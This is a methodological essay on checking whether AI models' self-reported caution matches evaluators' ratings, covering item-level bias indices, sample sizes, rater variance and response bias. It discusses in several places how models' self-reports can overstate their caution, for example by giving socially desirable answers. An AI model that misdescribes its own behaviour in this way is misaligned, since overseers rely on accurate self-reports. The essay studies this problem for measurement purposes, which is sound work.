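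Squared points are hard to interpret, so other indices use plain score points. *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (2024) describes the usual choices as averaging the gap between the two expected totals, its absolute value or its square. The average of the plain gap is a signed index, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. This can happen across items, as in the table, or across systems. Suppose evaluators' scores depend less on caution than self-reports do, so that on every item they are half a point lower than the self-reports for the more cautious half of the models and half a point higher for the rest. The totals then differ by two points for every model, but the average gap is 0.

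*Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire in adolescents and emerging adults* uses separate indices for these two kinds of cancellation. The last three rows of this table are in score points:

| Question | Index | Opposite items | Gap reverses between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the sources on one item? | NCDIF | 4 per item | 0.25 per item |
| How much does one item add to the DTF? | CDIF | 0 per item | 1 per item |
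| How far apart are the totals? | DTF | 0 | 4 |
| Does one source give higher totals on average? | Signed test difference | 0 | 0 |
| By how much do the totals differ for a typical system? | Unsigned expected test score difference | 0 | 2 |
| How large are the item gaps before any cancel? | Unsigned test difference | 8 | 2 |

An unsigned DTF statistic can be 0 even when items differ. The one used in *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* measures the average area between the two curves of expected totals. It detects curves that cross, but the curves in the caution example coincide, so the area is 0. Only an index that removes the sign from each item's gap before adding the gaps can show that the items differ.

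A developer who plans to use part of a scale can treat those items as a separate, smaller test. Oshima and Morris call this differential bundle functioning. Items A and B have a combined gap of −4, so the bundle's noncompensatory index is 16, but its compensatory index within the full scale is 0.

All of these indices need anchors. Van der Linden, Raju and Fleer (1995), in *IRT-based internal measures of differential functioning of items and tests*, point out that CDIF, unlike NCDIF, doesn't assume that the other items are unbiased. But both indices compare the two sources at the same θ, so the sources first need a common scale. The DTF of 0 in the caution example assumes that equal totals mean equal latent levels. If C and D are the unbiased items instead, the evaluators see more caution than the models report, and they score A and B each four points too low for that level (ignoring the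 ends of the answer scale). The DTF would then be 64. Oshima and Morris recommend a two-step form of purification, which in this example would remove all four items and leave no anchor.

It is also difficult to decide how large an index must be before an item is flagged. Raju once recommended flagging items whose NCDIF exceeds $0.006(k-1)^2$, where $k$ is the number of possible answers. With five answers this is 0.096, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.3 points. In later simulations, the right cut-off depended on the sample size and the statistical model, and a newer method uses simulation to derive a cut-off for each data set.

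In *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, Wyman and Zhang (2026) estimate from a rough Google Scholar search that about 1.6% of DIF studies report an effect size. Without sizes and directions, readers can't work out whether the flagged items cancel. Wyman and Zhang compared 15 measures in simulations and recommend reporting three for each item, including one with a sign. But they introduced DIF in at most a fifth of the items and always shifted those items in the same direction, so the simulations don't show how the measures behave when large shifts cancel.

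### Nine language models rating hate speech

Real raters can also agree closely on overall scores while differing on items. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate social media comments on ten items. On some items, the models judged whether a comment was negative, disrespectful or insulting. On others, they judged whether it dehumanised a group, called for violence or called for mass killing, and on one they judged directly whether it was hate speech. The comments and items come from an existing collection of about 50,000 comments rated by 11,143 people.

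Sachdeva and Boudol analysed the ratings with a many-facet Rasch model, which adds a term for the rater to the Rasch model that Song and Hong used:

$$\ln\frac{P(x = k)}{P(x = k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, and $\delta_i$ and $\tau_k$ are again the difficulties of the item and the answer. The severity $\alpha_j$ is how reluctant rater $j$ is to give answers at the hateful end. All nine models were less reluctant than the median human rater. Across a larger set of 33 models, reluctance tended to increase with scores on a general capability index (correlation 0.52).

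Sachdeva and Boudol compared the two groups' scales by fitting the model once to human ratings and once to the language models' ratings. The two sets of scores for 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.916, but the item difficulties matched less well. Respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both scales, but a comment had to be much higher on the language models' scale to get high ratings for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The comparison uses only the sentiment item as an anchor, so these differences are relative to that item.

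In a separate analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol looked for the items on which each language model departed from the human scale, using 70 comments that more than 200 people had each rated. They fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at their human values and added a term $\mu_{ij}$ for each combination of item and language model. Of these 90 terms, 30 were significant at $p < 0.1$, a level that about nine would pass by chance. A joint test of all 90 terms makes chance a very unlikely explanation ($\chi^2 = 499.6$ with 90 degrees of freedom).

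All nine language models were more likely than expected to answer that a comment was hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to give high scores for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The item terms measure departures from each rater's overall severity, so some must be positive and others negative, as in a comparison at equal totals. The sizes of the departures and their consistent pattern across the nine models are therefore better evidence than the signs alone.

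People and language models disagreed especially strongly about two comments. One uses profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine language models. The other describes violence against disabled people. About 88% of both groups said it called for violence, but 75% of people and only one of the nine models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models interpret the severe items more literally than people do and apply the general label "hate speech" more broadly.

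These disagreements are compatible with a rank correlation of 0.916. If a rater is more reluctant to endorse the genocide item across all comments, the comments score lower on that item but their order stays much the same. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't limit the size of such shifts. The wide range of the comments, from supportive to genocidal, also raises the correlation. Sachdeva and Boudol took the rank correlation and the 30 significant terms from different sets of comments, so the study doesn't show directly how much the item shifts changed the scores of the 5,990 comments.

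Agreement among the language models also doesn't settle whether their ratings measure the same construct as human ratings. On the direct question about hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.86, but their average weighted kappa with the median human answer was 0.70, the lowest of the ten items. On the violence item, their alpha was 0.76 even though the answer thresholds were out of order, so at least one answer was not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness.

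The study also found shifts that depend on the prompt and the comment. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds fell by almost half. A further analysis tested each model with each of 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 model-group terms were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. An average over all the comments could hide these differences, just as a total hides differences between items.

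### Which cases are hard to judge

Two groups of evaluators can also agree on quality while having trouble with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 LLM judges scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group and then measured how far the actual scores were from the scores it predicted:

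$$H_{id} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} |y_{rid} - \hat y_{rid}|$$

In this formula, $y_{rid}$ is the score that rater $r$ gave summary $i$ on dimension $d$, $\hat y_{rid}$ is the predicted score, and $|R|$ is the number of raters. Cong and colleagues call $H$ residual hardness. If the model predicts that three raters will each give a 4 for consistency, and they give 2, 4 and 5, the residual hardness is 1.

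LLM judges' and people's estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. Their residual hardness correlated at only 0.15 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension. Cong and colleagues classed a combination as hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. For consistency, 75% of combinations were hard for the LLM judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking a summary against its article may be relatively difficult for LLM judges, whereas people's standards for good organisation may vary more.

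The correlation is 0.37 for quality and 0.15 for residual hardness partly because the two measures differ in noise. The quality estimates had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.95, so correcting for unreliability raises their correlation only to 0.41. Residual hardness is probably much less reliable, because it averages only a few absolute errors for one summary on one dimension. If its reliability were 0.3 in both groups, the corrected correlation would be about 0.5, and the groups could be about as well aligned on hardness as on quality.

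The choice of raters also affects the correlation for quality. The LLM judges were small models, with up to 14 billion parameters. When Cong and colleagues used only the seven largest judges and the three human experts, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. This supports their view that better agreement on quality doesn't bring agreement on hard cases, although three experts give an even noisier measure of hardness than eight raters.

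Residual hardness also doesn't show whether scores are above or below the prediction. If people all score a summary higher than predicted and the LLM judges all score it lower, the summary has high residual hardness for both groups. The measure therefore can't replace a signed comparison of the scores.

The hate speech study and the summary study compare evaluators with other evaluators. Neither includes a model's self-report, so their figures can't be used to estimate how far self-reports and ratings differ.

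### Are single items too noisy to compare?

One might object that only totals should be compared, since researchers validate questionnaires as whole scales and single items are noisy enough that differences between them are to be expected. Qin, Meng and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *ConvScale*. Their system turns a questionnaire into a conversation with an AI interviewer, then has a language model score each item from what the person said. They chose not to correlate the two sources' scores item by item because single items aren't meant to rank people consistently.

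Random error is a good reason to distrust a single item score for one model. Suppose the error in an item score has a standard deviation of one point in each source. The gap between the sources then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. But differential item functioning (DIF) is a gap that persists across many models. If the errors are independent, the average gap over 25 models has a standard deviation of only 0.28 points, and an average gap of two points would be about seven times that.

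The objection also assumes that adding up items reduces noise because they are separate attempts to measure the same construct, each with its own error. If that holds for both self-report and ratings, any half of the scale should show the same gap between them, apart from noise. In the caution example, the gap is four points in one direction for A and B and four points in the other direction for C and D. These items aren't interchangeable, so the usual reason for trusting a total over its items doesn't apply. A developer can check this on real data by splitting a scale in several ways and comparing the gaps.

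In *ConvScale*, 18 people answered a ten-item questionnaire about how well they cope with difficulties, and an AI system interviewed them about the same items. Total scores from the two sources correlated at 0.58. No item had a significant difference in level, but this doesn't show that item differences are harmless, because a test with 18 people misses most differences. On the first item, the reported statistics imply that only four people got different scores from the two sources, all in the same direction. Even so, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.125. Across the questionnaire, the differences leaned one way on three items and the other way on seven, so some of them cancelled in the total.

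The items were also less consistent with one another in the interview scores. Cronbach's alpha was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire, and only four of the ten items loaded clearly on the common factor, compared with nine on the questionnaire. Qin and colleagues regard these analyses as diagnostic signals rather than formal validation because the sample was so small.

They also showed participants the items on which the two scores differed and asked them to decide on a final score. Participants chose the AI's score in 38 of 72 cases, their own in 31 and a new one in three. Some thought they had been too modest in the questionnaire. Others said that the AI had relied on a single example, or that they had been thinking of life outside work. The AI's written justifications may have persuaded some participants, but the reasons participants gave suggest that the differences weren't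 all random error. Comparing only totals could miss these differences, because a person who was too modest on one item and whom the AI underrated on another could have matching totals.

### When cancellation matters

Cancellation is harmless when the set of items is fixed and every decision depends only on the total. Suppose a developer always uses all four caution items and sends models with a total below 13 for further review. Self-reports and ratings then lead to the same decision for all three models in the example. Removing the items with DIF would only make the scale shorter and less reliable. Oshima and Morris note that writing items with no DIF is often impractical, and that CDIF can help developers minimize a test's DTF. They advise checking the differences near any cut-off, because an average over all latent levels can hide a gap there.

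Dropping items can make the totals unequal. A developer who shortens the form to items A and B would conclude that models overstate their caution by four points, while one who keeps only C and D would conclude that they understate it by four points. Items can also drop out unintentionally. If evaluators leave item A blank because no transcript contains an ambiguous request, the middle model's remaining scores add up to 9.5 in the self-report and 11.5 in the ratings.

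Adding items has a similar effect. Suppose the developer adds an item about refusing dangerous requests, and it is scored like item A in both sources. The middle model's total becomes 18.5 in the self-report and 16.5 in the ratings. The earlier agreement between totals depended on having two items of each kind, so it could not have predicted this difference.

Training that targets one behaviour can make equal totals diverge even when the questionnaire stays the same. If the developer trains the middle model to ask before acting, and both the model and its evaluators then give item C a 5, the self-report rises by 2.5 points to 16.5, while the ratings rise by only half a point to 14.5. The totals now differ by two points because the model and its evaluators have come to agree on item C.

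Sometimes a single item matters more than the rest of the scale. Before giving the middle model access to a company's files, a developer might require a score of at least 4 for keeping to its instructions. The model gives itself 2.5 on that item and the evaluators give it 4.5, so it would pass on their rating but fail on its own. Because both totals are 14, a developer who compared only the totals would have no reason to look into the difference.

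## How many models, runs and raters a test needs

Comparing items takes more data than comparing totals, and with AI systems it isn't obvious what to count as one observation. In the study by Contreras, 25 models answered 344 items about 30 times each, so the sample size could be 25 models, about 750 completed questionnaires or about 258,000 answers.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes three units. The unit of observation is a single answer. The experimental unit is the smallest thing researchers sample or manipulate independently, and the unit of analysis is the level at which they draw a conclusion. Analysing one model's answers as if they came from independent participants is pseudoreplication.

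### Models, runs and personas

| Respondents | What differs between them | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training, size and developer | Whether models that call themselves more cautious also get higher ratings |
| Runs of one model | Random choice of words | How stable that model's answers are |
| Personas played by one model | The description in the prompt | Whether the model's answers and behaviour follow the same description |

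Studies of how stable a model's scores are should treat each run as a respondent. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) ran each personality scale 100 times on each model and used the spread of the scores as a counterpart to retesting a person.

Repeated runs of a single model can't show whether self-reported caution tracks rated caution. Each questionnaire run and each scenario run is a separate conversation, so random variation in one doesn't carry over to the other. If the runs are paired by number, the expected correlation between the two scores is therefore zero, even if the model's average description of itself is exactly right.

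Researchers can create as many persona respondents as their budget allows. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) simulated published media experiments with one persona for each original participant. But the description in a persona prompt can affect both the self-reports and the ratings. If a prompt tells a model to play a very careful assistant, the model will probably both claim to be careful and act carefully. Suppose the description correlates at 0.8 with both the self-reports and the ratings, and nothing else connects them. The self-reports and ratings will then correlate at 0.64 across personas, but at 0 across personas with the same description.

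Adding personas makes the 0.64 correlation more precise, but it still only measures how consistently one model follows a description. It doesn't show whether the model describes itself accurately without one. Researchers can check whether the descriptions account for the correlation by giving many characters the same description and seeing if any correlation remains.

### What happens when runs count as respondents

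The usual confidence interval for a correlation $r$ uses Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back to correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.40, this gives:

| Independent respondents | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
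| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 270 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| 750 | 0.34 to 0.46 |

With 25 models, the data are compatible with both almost no relationship and a strong one. The last row counts 30 runs of each model as 750 respondents, which gives false precision because a 26th model could still be quite unlike the other 25. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same point about repeated answers to a single prompt.

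Contreras avoided this error by weighting the runs so that each model counted once, and estimated that distinguishing a true correlation of 0.40 from zero with 80% power would take about 50 models. Narrowing the interval around that correlation to about ±0.10 takes about 270 models.

More runs still make each model's score less noisy. If a model's answers to an item have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the mean of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.13.

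### Why models of one family are not independent

The table assumes independent models, but models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are built directly from others. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models that all derive from one set of weights, Qwen 2.5-7B. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), 21 public models with the same architecture fall into only six unrelated groups. Models from different developers can also be related. In the same tests, Mistral's Miqu-70B was not independent of Meta's Llama 2.

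Related models also give somewhat similar answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models on one-word answers, such as the name of a fruit, and measured how often two models gave the same unusual answer. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the sample, the most similar model was a relative, compared with 43 expected by chance. No pair was unusually similar once the analysis accounted for how often and how far each model strays from common answers.

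Contreras's 25 models come from 17 developers, four of which contributed two to four models each. If scores from the same developer's models correlate at 0.5, an average over the 25 models is about as precise as an average over 16 independent models. A correlation between two scores that both cluster this strongly is about as precise as one from 20 independent models.

Leaving out one family at a time shows whether a result depends on that family. When Contreras did this, removing OpenAI's four models changed the verbosity factor a great deal. Its new loadings had a congruence of only 0.61 with the original ones, so that factor may partly describe how OpenAI's models differ from the rest. The check reveals less about the 13 of 17 families that consist of one model, because dropping one model out of 25 rarely changes much. It also can't detect the effect of something all the families share,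 such as training on the same web pages.

### Sample sizes in research on people

The samples recommended for item tests in studies of people are usually far larger. In *A simulation study provided sample size guidance for differential item functioning*, Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2009) simulated short health questionnaires and tested them for differential item functioning (DIF) with ordinal logistic regression. Detecting moderate uniform DIF with at least 80% power took 200 respondents per group, or 300 if the scale had only two items. Detecting non-uniform DIF took considerably more respondents.

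Wyman and Zhang use 250 respondents as the minimum for the graded response model, and *Scale length does matter*, a simulation of invariance tests, treats 250 per group as relatively small. An invariance model for the four caution items in both sources has 29 parameters to estimate, so a sample of 25 AI models would have fewer respondents than parameters. The parameters are eight loadings, eight intercepts, eight error variances, four correlations between matching items' errors and one correlation between the latent levels.

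Matching can fail even in large samples. Allahyari, Jafari and Bagheri (2016) found in *A Simulation Study to Assess the Effect of the Number of Response Categories* that power fell below 0.36 when the two groups' latent levels were strongly skewed in opposite directions. This could happen if most models' self-ratings were near the top of the caution scale and most of the evaluators' ratings were near the bottom, since few self-ratings and evaluator ratings would then have similar totals.

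A small sample can reveal a large shift. According to *DIF matters*, a test with 200 respondents per group can detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations with 80% power. By the same arithmetic, 25 per group can detect about 0.8. Pairing each model's self-report with its own rating lowers the detectable difference to about 0.6 if the two scores still correlate at 0.5 after matching. Averaging over runs and raters also makes one model's score less noisy than one person's single answer, so a model counts for somewhat more than a person in these calculations, by an amount that depends on where the noise comes from.

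### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in scores among its sources. The sources are models, items, prompt wordings and runs for self-reports, and models, scenarios, raters and runs for ratings. The theory also includes interactions between sources. A rater who is strict about everything contributes to the rater main effect, while a rater who is strict only about certain models contributes to the model-by-rater interaction.

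Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this to benchmarks that LLM judges score. For comparing models, the error variance of an average rating is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mpj}}{n_p n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_p n_j n_r}$$

where $m$ stands for models, $p$ for scenarios and $j$ for judges, and the $n$'s are the numbers of scenarios, judges and runs. The generalizability coefficient, $\sigma^2_m/(\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_\delta)$, is a reliability that accounts for all these sources of error at once.

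Because the second term doesn't contain the number of scenarios, the coefficient for a single judge can't exceed $\sigma^2_m/(\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mj})$, however many scenarios the judge scores. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot tasks, Anand put this ceiling at 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current ones. Based on the full panel, a test with 30 questions would need 25 judges to reach 0.8. Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. On matched questions, MT-Bench's own scoring template, with its 1–10 scale and reference answers, cut it from 18 to 3.

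These estimates are less certain than the number of systems suggests, because Anand's 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each. But the ceiling follows from the formula, and self-reports collected with a single prompt wording also have a ceiling.

The formula leaves out the judges' main effect, which doesn't change the ranking if every judge scores every model. When the actual numbers matter, that effect counts as error too, as in the agreement ICC. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, provides figures for this case. Twelve LLM judges each scored the same 977 Brazilian essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The variance was 4,048 between judges, 245 for judges by essay topic, 3,471 for judges by essay and 1,877 between runs. From these figures one can work out the typical error in an essay's score under different designs:

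| Scores per essay | Error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 98 points |
| One judge, 30 runs | 88 points |
| Three judges, one run each | 57 points |

Adding two judges helps much more than adding 29 runs. Sunkavalli notes that rerunning the same judge makes its score more stable but not more accurate.

The share of error from each source differs from task to task. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between judges made up 43.8% of the error variance on a safety benchmark, while about 80% came from the choice of questions on a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once. On the safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each lowered the projected standard error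 by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight replications would have lowered it only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Partial pooling

When a test includes few models, partial pooling can make the estimates steadier. It moves each estimate towards the average of similar ones, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose evaluators score item A 1.0 point lower than models do, with a standard error of 0.3, and the average shift over all items is 0.4 points lower. If true shifts vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.3, the pooled estimate is halfway between the two, at 0.7 points lower. With only four items, though, it is hard to estimate how much true shifts vary, so the result depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about that variation.

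Partial pooling can also account for families of related AI models. Linguists face the same problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that separates the features a language shares with its family from those specific to it. In an analysis of word order and affixes, the correlation between families had a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.86. The correlation between languages within families had an interval of −0.67 to 0.98, so the data provided almost no information about it. A study of AI models might likewise provide some evidence about developers but very little about models from the same developer.

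### Why a non-significant test does not show that items match

If the random error in each source's item scores has a standard deviation of one point, the average gap over 25 models has a standard error of 0.28 points. A test at the 5% level would then miss a true half-point gap more than half the time, so "no significant DIF" could just mean that the sample was too small.

An equivalence test takes a mismatch, rather than a match, as its null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a margin, such as ±0.3 points, and concludes that the item matches only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) develops this approach for regression models and cites Casabianca and Lewis's version for the Mantel–Haenszel test.

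With 25 models, the 90% interval extends almost half a point either side of the estimate, so an item would fail even if the observed gap were zero. If the true gap is zero, an item needs about 190 models for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the noise in both self-reports and ratings reduces that to about 48. Adding runs and raters can halve the noise only if it comes from variation between runs and between raters, not from real differences between models in the gap between self-report and ratings on that item.

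Sunkavalli's study shows how a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can lead to different conclusions. It tested whether a judge's agreement with human scores changed by no more than 0.02 when the developer released a new version. From Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the 90% interval for the change was −0.013 to 0.030. This interval contains zero, so it gives no clear evidence of a change, but it also extends past the margin, so it gives no evidence of equivalence. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the interval was −0.021 to −0.001, so agreement probably fell, though the drop may be too small to matter.

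### A design for the caution scale

A study of the caution scale could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are judgement calls, and a pilot should revise them.

A test should include 60 models from at least 30 developers, and researchers should check the ancestry of any with public weights. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models, so a sample of this size is feasible. If all 60 were independent, an observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.59.

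For each of the four behaviours, the test needs four items, two of them reverse-keyed. Evaluators should get the same 16 items with only the subject changed. Five of Meyer and colleagues' models gave the same answer to all 300 items of a personality inventory, which is easy to mistake for a strong trait if every item is keyed in the same direction. The test also needs ten runs of each item under each of three prompt wordings, which take no more calls than 30 runs of one wording.

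The transcripts come from five scenarios for each behaviour, and every model gets all 20. Each scenario needs to give the behaviour a chance to occur. For example, item C needs tasks with missing information, and item D needs explicit limits that a model might exceed. Raters can answer "no opportunity", and researchers should replace any scenario that often gets this answer in the pilot. Each model also gets a set of ambiguous requests, and the number it declines serves as a fixed reference point outside the questionnaire.

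**Raters.** The scenarios form five sets, each with one scenario per behaviour, and six people rate each set. Each rater reads all 60 models' transcripts for their set, 240 in total, in random order. Raters don't see the self-reports or the models' names, including any names in the transcripts. A second panel can consist of LLM judges, preferably from several developers, because Anand found that judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them.

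**Order of tests.**

1. Set aside models that give nearly the same answer to every item.
2. Estimate the variance components. Stop if either source's total has a reliability below 0.7, and add whichever observations the components favour.
3. Compare the items, first with the counted refusals as the fixed point for item A and its variants, then with each behaviour's items as anchors in turn. An item matches if the 90% interval for its gap lies within ±0.3 points and differs if the interval lies entirely outside. Otherwise the result is undecided.
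4. Correlate the two latent levels, and repeat this without each family.
5. Compare the sources' means only if the items match.

The researchers should publish these thresholds before collecting data. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (Scott, Fayers and colleagues, 2010) describes two established rules for the change in $R^2$. DIF counts as large from 0.26 under one rule and from 0.07 under the other, so a researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the data can often decide whether the DIF counts as large.

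The plan also has to specify how to combine results. Sunkavalli registered a prediction that LLM judges would match the accuracy of a second human rater, but didn't specify on how many of the four English essay sets. The best judge matched that accuracy on one set, and Sunkavalli counted the prediction as failed. For the caution scale, the plan could require all 16 items to match before a developer treats the two sources as interchangeable. That rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because one failure blocks the claim, but it makes a sound scale more likely to fail by chance.

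## What else moves self-report answers and ratings

Even with enough models, runs and raters, a study of caution can find a gap between self-report and ratings on an item for reasons that have little to do with caution. A model may tend to agree with any statement it reads, and an evaluator may rate every model strictly. Other influences affect both self-report and ratings, and make them agree even though neither has captured the model's behaviour.

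### Separating response bias from the trait

Meyer and colleagues separate a model's trait level from its response bias with a simple equation for its answers. For model $i$ and item $j$,

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, and $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait level θ is in points on the answer scale. The bias $b$ raises or lowers every answer by the same amount.

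Without noise, the model's mean answer is $F = \theta + b$ on forward items and $R = 2m - \theta + b$ on reverse items. Subtracting $R$ from $F$ removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward items such as "I tend to ask before acting" and 3.8 on reverse items such as "I tend to act first and ask later". With a midpoint of 3, its trait estimate is 3.2, which is only slightly cautious, and its bias is 1.0, because it tends to agree with both kinds of item.

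The same two means also show whether models differ mainly in the trait or in bias. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of $F$ and $R$ across models is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, which is negative when the trait varies more and positive when bias varies more. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $F$ and $R$, bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the combined variance of trait and bias.

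Meyer and colleagues calculated this for 56 models and 20,993 people who answered the same 300-item personality inventory. Across its five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the models' share only to 78–87%.

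The trait estimates for the 56 models cluster near the midpoint on all five traits, which suggests that item content often had little effect on the answers. Training all the models to be equally agreeable could also produce a small trait share, because the traits would then vary little between models, but the estimates should then cluster at a high level of agreeableness.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relationship was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open models. Their bias matched the median person's on two traits and was about twice the median person's on two others. These results suggest that the 81–90% figure may not apply to the most capable systems, but ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

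### How the choice of items changes the profile

A scale in which a proportion $p$ of the items are reverse-keyed gives an expected score of $\theta + b(1-2p)$ after the usual reverse scoring. Here are two models with the same trait level and opposite biases:

| Reverse-keyed items | Bias of +1.0 | Bias of −1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| A quarter | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Half | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| All | 2.2 | 4.2 |

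A developer can make either model look more cautious by choosing which items to include. The original caution scale (items A to D) has only forward items and is in the top row.

The bias also lowers the correlation with evaluators' ratings. If it accounts for 85% of the variation in a forward-only total, then even a noise-free total correlates with the trait at only $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 0.39. Perfect ratings of the trait would correlate with that total no more strongly, although they might agree closely with a balanced version of the same questionnaire.

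Response bias looks like differential item functioning (DIF) between forward and reverse items. Suppose a model's bias adds one point to each of its raw answers, and evaluators have no such bias. After reverse scoring, the model's self-ratings are one point too high on each forward item and one point too low on each reverse item. If most models are biased in the same direction, a DIF test comparing self-reports with evaluators' ratings will flag both kinds of item, with opposite signs. On a scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, the shifts cancel in the total score.

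Meyer and colleagues found some models biased in one direction and some in the other. These biases can average out across models, so a test for a mean shift may find nothing even though most of the individual scores are wrong. The bias still shows up in the correlations, because answers to forward-scored items rise and fall together more than the trait explains. One remedy is to add a second factor to the measurement model for response bias, which raises all the answers together before any are reverse-scored.

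Bias also makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. After reverse scoring, two items with the same keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, but two with opposite keying have only $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. Across 29 instruments, the average correlation between items tended to be lower when a larger proportion of items were reverse-keyed, with r = −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero and alpha could be negative. The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt format, answer order and method of reading the answer that Meyer and colleagues tried.

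Some of the 29 instruments were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. A model that prefers the option labelled B looks risk-seeking if B is always the risky lottery. So researchers who check a self-report against a model's choices have to balance the labels in the choice task as well.

### Socially desirable answers

Balanced keying doesn't correct for a model giving answers that make a good impression. A model with a caution level of 3.0 and no response bias would average 3.0 on both forward and reverse items. If it instead gives answers that look careful, agreeing more with "I tend to ask before acting" and less with "I tend to act first and ask later", the means could become 3.8 and 2.2. The formulas would then give a trait estimate of 3.8 and a bias of 0.

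The estimators count all 0.8 points as caution because the desirable answers are also the ones a more cautious model would give. If models differ in how strongly they favor desirable answers, the estimators count those differences as trait variance. Some of the 10–19% of between-model variation that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may therefore be differences in desirable responding.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how far socially desirable answers can move a score. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 characters with assigned personalities. Each character answered 60 statements on a seven-point scale, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to make a really good impression.

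For each trait, the effect size is the average shift between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across characters:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{SD_\Delta}$$

A positive value always means a shift towards the more desirable end of the trait, which is low for neuroticism and high for the other four. The shifts were positive and significant at the 1% level for all 45 combinations of model and trait. Okada and colleagues treat average shifts above 0.5 as a reason to avoid a format, and most models exceeded that on the rating scale. But $d_z$ depends on how uniform the shifts are as well as how large. If the 50 characters shift by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, $d_z$ is 2.

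The same study tested a remedy that makes the models choose between statements that sound equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and an optimisation program paired statements that had similar ratings but described different traits. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both scored 9.00. A character answers on a seven-point scale from "left describes me much more accurately" to "right describes me much more accurately", so it cannot fully claim both virtues.

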